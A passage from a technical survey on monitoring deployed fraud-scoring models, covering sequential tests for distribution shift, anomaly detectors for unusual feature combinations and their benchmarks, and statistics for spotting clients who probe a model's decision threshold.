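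In simulations from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), the wealth didn't grow when a harmful shift was present from the first query, since there were no earlier data to compare with. When the shift came early in deployment, the monitor detected it in only a small fraction of 50 runs, although it cut the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also point out that these monitors don't generally distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

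Bhattacharyya and Ramdas keep the growing pool but continually start new bets. In their simulation, the mean of normally distributed scores rose by 1.2 standard deviations. With α at 5%, the restarted version detected the change about 350 times faster than the standard one when the change came at the latest points they tested. Their results on optimal delay require a long period before the change, because after an early change the pre-change data soon become a negligible part of the pool.

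### A fixed reference with restarts

Comparing new scores only with a fixed set of reference data is the obvious remedy, but it introduces another error. If a reference sample of 1,000 payments contains too few high scores by chance, the scores of normal payments will always seem slightly high. A monitor that adjusts its bets using past results will start betting on this difference and eventually raise a false alarm.

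The monitor in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) computes the fraction of reference scores at or below each new score. Without a shift, this fraction should average about 0.5, and the monitor bets on whether the average has moved up or down. It subtracts a penalty from every bet to cover the possible error in the reference. With 1,000 reference scores and a 95% error band, the penalty is 0.043, so a bet makes money only if the average moves by more than that. In the running example, doubling the share of high scores moves the average from 0.50 to 0.55, which barely exceeds the penalty. With 18,000 reference scores, the penalty would be about 0.01 and the same shift would be much easier to detect.

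In October 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a version that also handles late changes. Shaer's method learns a single bet over the whole stream and needs several settings, including a warm-up period and a minimum bet size, whose best values depend on when the change will come. Liu and colleagues start a new learner at every query and divide the initial wealth among the learners as in the table above. Each learner averages over all possible bets, giving more weight to those that have done well since it started. The company chooses only α and δ, where δ is the chance that the reference error exceeds its band. With both at 5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 9.75%.

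They tested it on artificial scores whose mean rose by one standard deviation, with 1,000 reference scores. The older method's median delay was 24 observations when the change was immediate and 216 when it came after 4,000 quiet observations. With the later change, the new method detected 90% of changes within 72 observations, compared with 245 for the older one. They also tested it on ImageNet-C, a collection of photos with added noise, blur and other corruptions, using a classifier's uncertainty about each photo as the score. After 8,000 clean photos, the median delay was 51 photos with the new method and 245 with the older one. The older method was slightly faster when the change came after 125 photos.

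The theory assumes independent scores from one distribution before the change and another after it. It doesn't cover changes that come and go, and its delay bounds don't cover gradual changes, although the experiments included some gradual drifts. Time and memory both grow at least with the square of the number of observations, so a company with a million payments a day would probably have to run the method on a sample or on hourly summaries.

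A month earlier, Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, had found a way to use a fixed reference without a penalty. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the chance that the next score falls in a given gap is

(1 + number of new scores already in the gap) / (n + t)

where t is the number of the new score. The formula accounts for errors in the reference, because a gap that is wider than it should be collects more scores and its predicted probability rises. Bets against these probabilities are exactly fair for independent scores.

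Kuang and Xia compared methods on CIFAR-10-C, a similar collection of small corrupted photos, with very little reference data. All the photos in the stream were severely corrupted from the start. The table gives the number of photos each method needed to reach an 80% chance of detection:

| Method | 20 reference photos | 30 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kuang and Xia, bet on higher or lower scores | 28 | 23 | 20 |
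| Kuang and Xia, same bet plus one on the spread | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| Standard conformal test martingale | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Shaer and colleagues | not within 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

The method in the second row is slower here but can detect more kinds of change. When Kuang and Xia simulated scores that became more spread out around the same centre, methods that bet only on higher or lower scores almost never detected the change within 1,000 observations, while methods that included a bet on the spread almost always did.

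They also prove that a small reference limits every method that works for any distribution, however long the stream. With 20 normally distributed reference scores and an α of 5%, no such monitor can have more than about a 72% chance of ever detecting a shift of half a standard deviation. The company can measure current traffic very precisely from an endless stream, but it still has only 20 examples of normal traffic to compare it with.

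### Learning what to bet on

A single score is convenient for payments, but text and images can change in too many ways for an operator to list in advance. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lets an e-detector learn the direction of the change. At each step, the monitor picks a point where a change might have occurred and trains a classifier to distinguish the items before it from those after it. It then bets that the next item will resemble the later items more than a set of reference items does. The bet can depend on everything seen so far, but the monitor must fix it before seeing the next item and must not train the classifier on the reference items.

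The guarantee is approximate because the reference items provide only an estimate of the classifier's output on normal data. The average run length approaches the intended minimum as the reference set grows. The proof requires the reference items to be independent draws from normal data and independent of the stream. In simulations, 30 reference items were enough, but 10 were too few when the target run length was 10,000.

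One version of the monitor uses a numerical representation of each item. Another has a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, propose yes-or-no questions whose answers seem to be changing. When mentions of ambience in restaurant reviews rose from 52% to 88%, the version with questions was faster than every monitor except one given the true direction of change, which was only slightly faster. A combination of the two versions was fastest on bird photos, both when yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% and when white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. A fixed monitor that looked for reviews resembling a written description of the ambience shift was surprisingly slow. Knowing what will change may not help much if the description poorly matches how the data represent it.

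The third dataset came from an AI scribe, software that drafts clinical notes, in the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor updated its model on February 25, 2026 and disclosed little beyond the date. Zhou and colleagues used 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after, and monitored the differences between each draft and the version the clinician signed. All the learning monitors detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones. The combination and the version with numerical representations were fastest, perhaps because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts. The questions were more useful for explaining the change. On average, those about unneeded content applied to 79% of notes before the update and 60% after.

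This is a real shift in a deployed system, but the experiment built many short streams by sampling notes from before and after the update. It therefore doesn't measure how often the monitor would raise false alarms on notes in their original order. The shift seems to have been an improvement, since many of the rheumatologists reported better-organized drafts. An alert would have been correct, and useful to a hospital that hadn't heard about the update, but it wouldn't have meant that the scribe was making more errors.

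### Betting on errors

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, bet directly on the model's errors. The operator sets a tolerated error rate ε, and each label gives a loss z between 0 and 1, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. The wealth is then multiplied by

1 + λ(z − ε)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from past losses. If ε is 0.1 and λ is 1.11, an error doubles the wealth and a correct decision multiplies it by 0.889. These are the same factors as before, so a rise in the error rate to 20% would again take about 67 labelled queries to detect if it came at the start. A harmless shift in the inputs has no effect on the wealth unless the error rate exceeds ε.

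The experiments compared this monitor with a simple running average of the losses that raises an alert above ε. One stream consisted of photos mixed with a growing share of house-number images, which the model was supposed to flag as outliers. Another used satellite images from successive years, and a third used measurements from a ship's gas turbine as it wore out. Each experiment tried many possible decision thresholds, with ε and the permitted chance of a false alarm both at 10%. The table gives the mean delay in steps:

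| Stream and losses used | Betting | Running average | Decision thresholds at which the running average raised too many false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photos, all past losses | 563 | 408 | 4% |
| Photos, last 50 | 349 | 77 | 71% |
| Satellite images, last 365 | 239 | 137 | 3% |
| Turbine, last 50 | 394 | 146 | 9% |

The betting monitor raised no false alarms in any of these cases. Its mean delay was longer than the running average's, but the comparison makes the running average look better than it is, because an alert before the error rate crosses ε counts as a negative delay and lowers the mean.

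The method assumes that the label arrives immediately after each decision. In card fraud, the usual wait for labels adds to the 67 queries, so researchers have also tried monitors that use only a few labels or the disagreement between models. The guarantee also applies to each decision threshold separately, so an operator who watches a hundred thresholds and reacts to the first alert has a higher chance of a false alarm.

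### Seasons and bursts

Traffic that follows the calendar, as the Belgian card payments did, isn't exchangeable, because a payment's score is related to its place in the stream. Suppose 10% of payments in the reference data have high scores, but 16% do every Saturday. The CUSUM monitor with a guaranteed average of 100 days between false alarms would raise an alert after about 1,500 payments, or roughly two minutes into Saturday. This wouldn't violate the guarantee, which covers only traffic that doesn't change.

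A higher alarm level would hardly help. Squaring the run length, from 100 million payments to 10 quadrillion, only doubles the delay, so the alert would come about four minutes into Saturday. Because delay grows so slowly with run length, a sequential monitor is very sensitive to any lasting mismatch with its reference. The company could compare Saturdays with earlier Saturdays, but that leaves less reference data for each kind of day. Another option is to change what counts as normal. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) weights the data in a conformal test martingale so that the martingale can test a hypothesis other than strict exchangeability.

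Bursts cause false alarms even if the overall rate stays the same. If one customer retries a high-scoring payment and five such scores arrive in a row, the bet on high scores multiplies its wealth by 32. With independent scores, this would happen in about one in 100,000 sequences of five, but retries could make it common. Counting each client once an hour, for example, would remove many of these runs but also hide some of a probing client's activity.

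The method of Timans and colleagues doesn't require independent observations, and a change of season is harmless if the error rate stays below ε throughout. But the guarantee requires the expected loss to be at most ε at every step, given everything that has happened so far. If errors come in bursts, the expected loss just after an error can be far above ε even when the long-run average is well below it. In the theory, an alert during such a burst isn't a false alarm, but an operator who cares about the monthly error rate would probably call it one.

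## Theory and benchmarks: finding unusual feature combinations

The tests so far compare a whole batch or stream with the reference data. To find an unusual feature combination in a single payment, the company needs an anomaly score, a number that measures how strange that payment is.

Suppose one feature is the payment amount and another is the cardholder's average spending. The company standardises both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation is 0.9, because people who usually spend a lot tend to make large payments. A payment at (1.5, −1.5) is a large purchase on the card of someone who normally spends little. Neither value is unusual on its own, since about 13% of values of a normally distributed feature lie at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. An alarm level low enough to catch this payment through either feature would therefore flag at least 13% of all traffic.

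The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For two standardised features x and y with correlation ρ, its square is

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

This gives 8.55/0.19 = 45 for (1.5, −1.5), but 0.45/0.19, or about 2.4, for (1.5, 1.5). The two features usually move together, so their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45, and a difference of 3 is 6.7 standard deviations. If the features are jointly normal, about 31% of payments are at least as far out as (1.5, 1.5), but only about one in six billion is as far out as (1.5, −1.5).

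With more features, the company computes their means μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how each pair varies together. It then measures the distance d of a payment x from the mean using d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ). The formula treats normal traffic as a single cluster. If private and business customers form two clusters, a payment halfway between them fits neither, but it lies close to the overall mean, so its distance is small.

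### Other detectors

For categories such as merchant type, the company can count pairs. If value a occurs in a fraction p(a) of reference payments, value b in p(b), and both together in p(a,b), the surprise score is

log [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The score is zero if the values occur together as often as expected by chance, and negative if they do so less often. Suppose 1% of payments are at school canteens and 4% are between midnight and 5 a.m. If the two features were unrelated, 400 night-time canteen payments would be expected in a million. If a million reference payments contain only two, the score is ln(2/400), or −5.3. The score is unreliable when the expected count is small. If each value occurs in 0.1% of payments, one joint occurrence is expected in a million, and there is a 37% probability of finding none even if the features are unrelated. Pair counts also miss unusual combinations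 of three values whose pairs are all common.

A nearest-neighbour detector scores a new payment by its distance to the k-th most similar reference payment, without assuming any shape for normal traffic. If business payments are sparse, they may all receive high anomaly scores. The local outlier factor (LOF) accounts for this by comparing the density of reference payments around the new payment with the density around its neighbours. Irrelevant features weaken both methods. If the company adds 98 unrelated features to the example, the squared distance between two ordinary payments averages 200, with a standard deviation of 28. The squared distance between a payment with the strange pair and an ordinary payment averages only 202.5.

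An isolation forest uses random splits instead of distances. To build each tree, it draws a small sample of reference payments, often 256, and divides it in two at a random cut-off on a random feature. It keeps splitting until each payment is alone, and builds perhaps 100 trees this way. Unusual payments tend to end up alone after few splits, so a short average path means a high anomaly score. The method is fast, but each split uses only one feature. To pick out (1.5, −1.5) by its combination of values, a tree has to split on both features, and with 100 features, ten random splits include both less than 1% of the time.

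Reconstruction detectors predict parts of a payment from the rest. In the example, the detector predicts average spending of 1.35 from an amount of 1.5. The actual value is −1.5, so the error is 2.85, compared with a typical error of 0.44. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) builds such a detector, TabPFN-OD, from a neural network pretrained to make predictions on tables. The detector selects some features, predicts each one from all the other features, and averages the errors.

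Density models estimate p(x), the probability density of normal traffic at x, and flag payments where it is low. A Gaussian mixture model adds up several clouds, so it can represent private and business customers separately. A normalizing flow is a neural network that reversibly transforms each payment x into a point z, in such a way that normal traffic follows a standard normal distribution. Then

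log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

where the last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x.

### Most payments are unusual in some way

A hundred features make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If the company checks every pair, and each check flags 0.1% of payments independently of the others, a normal payment has a 0.7% chance (0.999⁴⁹⁵⁰) of passing them all. The monitor would flag about 99% of traffic and raise an average of five flags per payment. Real checks overlap because many pairs share a feature, so the share of traffic flagged would be lower, but it could easily still be far too high. Checking triples would be worse, since there are 161,700 of them.

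One remedy is to combine all the features in a single anomaly score and set one alarm level. Deng (2026), in *When Identical Rows Disagree*, does this by setting aside m normal rows for calibration and computing

p = (1 + number of calibration rows that score at least as high) / (1 + m)

If the company flags a payment when p is at most 0.001, the average false-positive rate is at most 0.1%, however many features there are. This threshold requires at least 999 calibration rows. The guarantee no longer holds if normal traffic drifts. Deng counts identical rows once, so the rate applies to distinct rows. In tests on 100 real tables, the false-positive rates were close to the intended rates.

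A joint score can dilute a single odd pair. If a model uses 100 features and 98 of them are unrelated to any other, the squared Mahalanobis distance of normal payments averages 100, and an alarm level of 149 flags 0.1% of them. Payments with the strange pair average 143, so the monitor would flag only about 31% of them, even though the pair alone would occur in one in six billion normal payments.

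A short list of meaningful pairs avoids the dilution. With 20 pairs and a false-positive rate of one in 20,000 for each, the total false-positive rate is at most 0.1%. The alarm level for each pair's squared distance is then about 20, well below 45. In theory, the company could check all 4,950 pairs at one in five million each and still catch the payment. But real features are rarely normally distributed, so the company has to set the levels from data. A million reference payments are too few to set a one-in-five-million level, but they include about 50 examples of what happens once in 20,000. The drawback of a short list is that, like the rule about two continents within an hour, it covers only combinations somebody thought of.

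The company can also track the number of rare payments instead of examining each one. If a joint score flags 0.1% of normal payments, a company with a million payments a day expects about 1,000 flags, with a standard deviation of about 32 if payments are independent. A clock fault that adds 200 flags would stand out. Weekends and repeat customers add variation, so in practice the alarm level has to be somewhat higher than this standard deviation suggests. A single thief won't noticeably change the daily count, so it is better for detecting faults and large attacks than isolated frauds. Counting flags for each client can also reveal accounts that send many unusual queries, which may be a sign of model copying.

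### Benchmarks on tables

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) was for several years the standard comparison of these detectors. It tested 30 detectors on 57 datasets with labels marking some rows as anomalies, such as cases of fraud or disease. Fourteen of the detectors used no labels, and none of those 14 was statistically better than the others.

Han and colleagues also made artificial "dependency anomalies" from real tables by keeping each feature's distribution but drawing the features independently, which produces common values in uncommon combinations. The nearest-neighbour detector had the best average rank, followed by LOF. Most detectors trained with labelled anomalies did worse than nearest neighbours, perhaps because a few examples can't represent the many ways a combination can be wrong.

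Two of their other tests are relevant to a company choosing reference data. When irrelevant features made up half the input, the performance of detectors that used few or no labels fell by up to 10%. When each anomaly appeared six times, the median performance of detectors without labels fell by 16%. If the company later uses its traffic as reference data, a script that repeatedly submits the same odd payment could therefore make that payment look normal.

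Ding and colleagues argue that the anomalies in ADBench are mostly extreme in many features at once, which favours nearest neighbours. Their successor has 2,446 datasets. In 790 of them, the anomalies are real faults, frauds, attacks and the like. Another 856 treat the largest class in a table as normal and the others as anomalous, and 800 are synthetic. They gave 14 detectors only normal rows as reference data and ranked them on each dataset by the precision of their alerts across all alarm levels. The table gives average ranks for some of them, where 1 is best:

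| Detector | All 2,446 datasets | 690 public datasets with real anomalies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OutFormer (neural network pretrained on synthetic tables) | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Ensemble of Gaussian mixtures | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| TabPFN-OD | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| LOF | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Isolation forest | 9.6 | 8.4 |

OutFormer comes from the same research group as the benchmark. Its average rank is only slightly better than that of the Gaussian mixtures, although the difference was significant in a paired test. The mixtures are slow to fit, and LOF needs no special hardware, so an operator could reasonably choose either. In November 2026, *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* still listed isolation forests among the competitive baselines for tables. That seems generous if the operator is looking for unusual combinations, because isolation forests averaged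 12th of 14 on the synthetic datasets.

In one group of synthetic datasets, the only anomalies are broken combinations of features. Ding and colleagues generated dependent features, then inverted or shuffled some of them in the anomalous rows. TabPFN-OD had the best average rank at 1.6, while the Gaussian mixtures and OutFormer both had 2.5. This makes sense because TabPFN-OD predicts features from each other. But each anomaly had about a third to two thirds of its features disturbed, and in ADBench all the features were independent. Neither benchmark tests how well a detector finds one odd pair among 100 features, where dilution matters most.

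Many real anomalies can be detected without looking at combinations of features. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) compared 14 detectors on the 47 tables in ADBench. Two detectors that treat each feature separately, ECOD and COPOD, had average AUCs of 0.74 and 0.75 for telling anomalies from normal rows. Isolation forests averaged 0.80, LOF 0.82 and a normalizing flow 0.86. Kim and colleagues used labels from these same tables to pick the settings with the best average, so an operator should expect somewhat lower AUCs. On the newer tables with real anomalies, Deng found a smaller gap between ECOD (0.67) and isolation forests (0.71).

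Detectors cannot avoid some errors on these benchmarks. Deng checked the 690 public tables with real anomalies and found 137 in which an anomaly was identical to a normal row in the reference data. In 147, identical rows had different labels. No detector can separate such rows, but the effect is usually small, and an AUC of at least 0.99 was still possible in all but 29 tables. Deng also points out that a row occurring 500 times could be 500 honest transactions, one transaction copied by a data-processing error, or a replay attack. A payment company can usually tell these apart because its log includes times and clients, which the published tables often lack.

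Benchmark anomalies are also much more common than fraud. They make up 10% of rows in the average ADBench dataset, but the card fraud table has only 492 frauds in 284,807 rows, or 0.17%, according to *Bagged Regularized k-Distances for Anomaly Detection* (2023). If a detector flags 80% of anomalies and 5% of normal rows, 64% of its alerts are anomalies when the anomaly rate is 10%, but under 3% are when the rate is 0.17%.

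### When foreign data look likely

Density models often give high densities to images unlike their training data, which should get low ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concluded that comparing densities can't identify inputs like the training data. Kim and colleagues cite a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles. When CIFAR-10 photos were paired with photos of house numbers, the model gave the house number the higher density in about 94% of pairs, so a monitor that flagged low densities would have done far worse than chance.

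Researchers disagree about the cause. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) attributes it to the fact that an input can have a high density without being typical. If payments have 100 independent standard normal features, the density is highest for a payment that is average on all of them. But payments typically have a squared distance from the mean of about 100, give or take 14, so one with a squared distance near 0 would be very unusual. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test whether densities are typical of normal data, not just whether they are low. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) notes that later work contested this explanation, and that others attribute the problem to the lower complexity of the foreign images or the way the data are coded.

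*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that the coding problem affects even a perfect model. Suppose the density of payments is 0.01 per euro at €1 and 0.002 per euro at €100. The €100 payment looks five times as unusual as the €1 payment. If the company records the natural logarithm of the amount instead, each density is multiplied by the amount, giving 0.01 and 0.2. The €1 payment then looks 20 times as unusual as the €100 payment, although both codings contain the same information.

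Knowing what is normal also isn't enough to tell what is likely to be foreign. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the probability that x is foreign depends on the ratio p(x | foreign)/p(x), and a density model provides only the denominator. In the paper's example, normal data have mean 0, foreign data have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. The correct density model flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUC of 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would flag only high values, but its AUC would be 0.92 because the foreign data happen to lie on that side.

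This problem seems much smaller for tables than for images. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the normalizing flow's AUC fell below 0.5 on only one of 47 tables, where most other detectors also did worse than chance. Plain density beat the typicality test overall. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between tables and images partly to the number of features. When they compressed photos from 1,024 components to 30, the AUC of a flow that had been confusing house numbers with normal photos rose from 0.08 to 0.35. They also estimated the number of independent directions in which the data vary. It was at most 2% of the number of features for images, but 39% to 81% for four example tables. Data for a fraud model whose 100 features are mostly averages and counts from the same card history might fall in between, so the model's operator should test a density model on known frauds before relying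 on it.

### When reference data are enough

A detector of foreign data has to learn from normal examples alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that if normal and foreign data overlap, a detector cannot in general approach the lowest possible error as its reference data grow. Suppose 1% of normal payments are for €200 to €300. The best detector accepts every payment in this range if thieves avoid it, but may flag every one if most of them come from thieves. The normal reference data are identical in both cases, so no amount of them can show which rule is better.

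*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection can be impossible even when normal and foreign data never overlap, because any finite sample fits infinitely many boundaries between them. Detection becomes possible if there is a known minimum distance τ between the two. A nearest-neighbour detector with an alarm level of τ can then accept every payment within τ of a reference payment, since nothing foreign can be that close, and flag the rest. As the reference data grow, the accepted region comes to cover nearly all normal traffic. Detection is also possible if the two kinds of data don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

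A minimum distance from normal traffic is plausible for some faults, such as amounts sent in cents. It is much less plausible for fraud, because a thief can buy the same groceries as the cardholder, or for probing, because the prober can deliberately make queries more like normal traffic. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

### Rare inputs and wrong outputs

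Even a perfect detector of rare inputs could flag payments the model scores correctly and miss ones it gets wrong. The model may handle a rare payment well if the features it relies on still mean the same thing. For example, a cardholder's first purchase in Iceland may be unlike anything in the reference data and still get a low score for good reasons. The model can also be wrong about very common payments, such as purchases of supermarket vouchers after thieves start buying them.

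Li and colleagues give examples of both kinds of mismatch from image models. Many photos in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, show several objects, so a model is unsure which label to give. Monitors based on the model's uncertainty tend to flag these photos even though they are normal for it. In an example of the opposite mismatch, the researchers trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The model had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, and a Mahalanobis detector using its internal features had an AUC of only 0.54. Across 14 ImageNet models, uncertainty measures missed over 60% of foreign images on average when the alarm level let through 95% of normal ones.

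Training a model to be unsure about foreign inputs can make it worse at handling harmless changes. When Li and colleagues did this with photos, accuracy fell by over 10% on images that showed the same kinds of objects under altered conditions. They suggest that for noisy photos or pictures from a different hospital, a model that copes with the change may be more useful than one that raises an alert.

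The sources here don't measure how often models for tabular data err on rare inputs, but even a high error rate on those inputs can account for few of a model's total errors. Suppose 0.1% of payments are rare, and the model is wrong about 10% of them and 1% of the others. Rare payments are then ten times as risky, so it makes sense to have someone check them. But they account for only about 1% of the model's errors. The other 99% are in ordinary payments, which a detector of unusual combinations would not flag.

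## Theory: why probing leaves a cluster near the decision threshold

A client probing for the decision threshold can send payments that each look ordinary, so a detector of unusual feature combinations may flag none of them. But an efficient search has to concentrate its queries near the threshold, and the company knows where the threshold is.

Suppose a company refuses payments that score 0.60 or more, which is Worldline's default on a scale of 0 to 1. A client wants to find the largest amount that will pass. Suppose also that, with everything else about the payment fixed, the score rises evenly from 0 at €0 to 1 at €1,000. The client can try the midpoint, keep the half of the range that contains the limit, and repeat:

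| Query | Amount | Score | Decision | Distance from threshold | Largest possible distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €500.00 | 0.500 | approve | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 2 | €750.00 | 0.750 | refuse | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| 3 | €625.00 | 0.625 | refuse | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 4 | €562.50 | 0.563 | approve | 0.038 | 0.063 |
| 5 | €593.75 | 0.594 | approve | 0.006 | 0.031 |
| 6 | €609.38 | 0.609 | refuse | 0.009 | 0.016 |
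| 7 | €601.56 | 0.602 | refuse | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 8 | €597.66 | 0.598 | approve | 0.002 | 0.004 |

After k queries, the remaining interval has width 1/2ᵏ and the latest query is at one end of it, so that query is at most 1/2ᵏ from the threshold, wherever the threshold is. For the seventh query, that distance is at most 0.0078. Every query from the seventh on is therefore within 0.01 of the threshold, so a search of 20 queries has at least 14 in that band. In the table, the fifth and sixth queries also happen to fall within it.

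Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu (2018), in *Private Sequential Learning*, study what an observer can learn from the queries in such a search without seeing the answers. Halving finds a value to within ε in log₂(1/ε) queries, the fewest possible. However, the observer then knows the value is within ε of the last query. The company's task is easier, because it already knows the threshold and only has to notice that the queries converge on it.

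Some searches don't concentrate their queries near the threshold. Tsitsiklis and colleagues also describe an evenly spaced grid, whose queries reveal nothing about the target because they don't depend on earlier answers. With steps of 0.01, the grid takes 99 queries instead of seven, and only two or three of them fall in the band. The grid would probably still look odd in payment traffic, because its scores are spread evenly and most ordinary payments score close to 0.

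The argument also holds only if the score changes gradually. If the score rises four times as fast near the limit, the search enters the band two queries later. If it jumps from 0.4 to 0.8 at €600, as it might in a model built from decision trees, the amounts still converge on €600 but no score falls in the band. The company would then have to look for converging amounts instead of scores in the band.

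Researchers developed this kind of detection for watermarks, which are hidden marks that a media player checks before it plays a film or song. To defeat the check, an attacker can submit altered copies and see which ones the player accepts. Barni, Comesana Alfaro and colleagues (2014), in *Are you threatening me?*, proposed detectors that recognise such an attack from a few queries. Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2017), in *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks*, note that these attacks generally produce many queries close to the boundary, and that the same approach applies to any yes-or-no decision. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) applied the idea to machine learning models, with a "security margin" around the boundary.

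### Counting queries in the band

To judge whether 14 out of 20 is unusual, the company needs the normal near-threshold share, p. If each of n queries falls in the band independently with probability p, the chance that at least k of them do is

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs from i = k to n and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i queries out of n. With a normal share of 2%, the chance of 14 or more out of 20 is about 6 in 10²⁰. The company could set a much lower alarm level. Six or more out of 20 has a chance of about 2 in a million, so a company that checks 100,000 clients a day would expect a false alarm about every five days.

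That calculation assumes all clients are alike, which is a much bigger problem than the choice of alarm level. Suppose one client in 10,000 is a shop whose payments fall in the band half the time. Such a shop has a 6% chance of having at least 14 of 20 payments in the band. A randomly chosen client then has a chance of about 6 in a million of reaching 14 without probing, which is 100 trillion times the binomial figure. A client that reaches 14 is therefore not typical, but it isn't necessarily probing. Where there is enough history, the company should compare each client's share of payments in the band with that client's past share.

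The count also has to be kept per client. In a pooled stream of 100,000 queries, about 2,000 normally fall in the band, with a standard deviation of 44. The prober's 14 queries add a third of one standard deviation, so nobody would notice them. About ten clients would have to probe at once to add three standard deviations. (A rise across the whole stream can have other causes, and some monitors use it, under the name margin density, as a sign of distribution shift.)

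Early work on watermarks assumed that each batch of queries came entirely from an attacker or entirely from honest users. *On the effectiveness of meta-detection for countering oracle attacks in watermarking* (Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, 2015) dropped this assumption. Tondi and colleagues (2017) compare detecting an attacker's queries in a mixed batch to finding a few large values in noise, where detection depends on what share of the total those values make up.

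Shared accounts therefore bring back part of the pooling problem. If a travel agency submits all its customers' payments under one key, one prober's 14 queries stand out by three standard deviations only if the count includes no more than about 1,100 other queries. The company can use shorter time windows or ask the agency to pass on a customer identifier, but a short window may split a slow search between two windows.

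If one person sends twenty queries from twenty accounts, each account has a count of zero or one, and none is unusual. The company can link accounts by device or card, though this will sometimes merge a family or an office into one client. It can also group similar queries regardless of account, which suits probing well because the queries in a search tend to resemble each other. Tondi and colleagues report that virtually all attacks of this kind search along a line between an accepted item and a refused one, so each query is roughly a blend of the same two items.

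Grouping queries by similarity requires storing them and comparing new ones with old ones, and it puts honest customers together whenever thousands of them buy the same €50 gift card. The method also conflicts with privacy. *VOW* (2026) presents a service that detects watermarks in language model text without access to the content of each query, so it can't identify related queries.

### How wide to make the band

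A wider band catches a search earlier but also contains more normal traffic. The table assumes that normal scores are evenly spread near the threshold, with 1% of queries in every 0.01 of score. It gives the number of queries that a halving search is certain to put in the band, and the chance that a typical client's traffic would contain at least that many:

| Band on each side of threshold | Normal share | Search of 10 queries | Search of 20 queries |
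| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 1 (2 in 100) | 11 (3 in 10²⁵) |
| 0.005 | 1% | 3 (1 in 10,000) | 13 (7 in 10²²) |
| 0.01 | 2% | 4 (3 in 100,000) | 14 (6 in 10²⁰) |
| 0.02 | 4% | 5 (2 in 100,000) | 15 (1 in 10¹⁷) |
| 0.05 | 10% | 6 (1 in 7,000) | 16 (3 in 10¹³) |

The ten-query column is more realistic for payments. Ten halvings find the limit to the nearest euro and 17 find it to the nearest cent, so few people would have reason to continue to 20. A band of 0.01 or 0.02 on each side works best for the shorter search and still leaves a very large margin for the longer one. A very narrow band would catch only searches that are easy to detect anyway.

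If the score is steep near the threshold, the band should be wider. The company also has to fix the width in advance, because the false-positive rate will be higher than calculated if an analyst tries several widths on each client and keeps the most striking result. The band has to move whenever the decision threshold does.

### A jump at the threshold

Economists look for a different pattern near cut-offs. Many of their studies compare people just above a cut-off with people just below it, such as those who narrowly qualified for a scholarship and those who narrowly missed it. The comparison can fail if people can choose their side. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed testing for this by checking whether the density of scores jumps at the cut-off.

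The test starts with a fine histogram in which no bin straddles the cut-off. On each side separately, it fits a straight line to the heights of the bins, with the most weight on those nearest the cut-off and none on those further away than a distance h. The two lines give two estimates of the density at the cut-off, f₊ from above and f₋ from below. The size of the jump is

θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

and for n scores its standard error is approximately

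√[ (24/5) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) / (nh) ]

If the density is fairly flat within h of the cut-off, nhf₊ is roughly N₊, the number of payments within h above it, and nhf₋ is roughly N₋, the number within h below. The standard error is then about √[4.8 (1/N₊ + 1/N₋)]. A plain comparison of the two counts would have 1 in place of 4.8. Fitting a slope reduces precision, but it matters for fraud scores because high scores are rarer than low ones, so the count below the threshold is naturally larger.

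Take a stream of 100,000 payments with 1,000 within 0.01 on each side of the threshold, and set h to 0.01. Two kinds of change give very different results:

| | Just below | Just above | Total in band | θ | θ / standard error |
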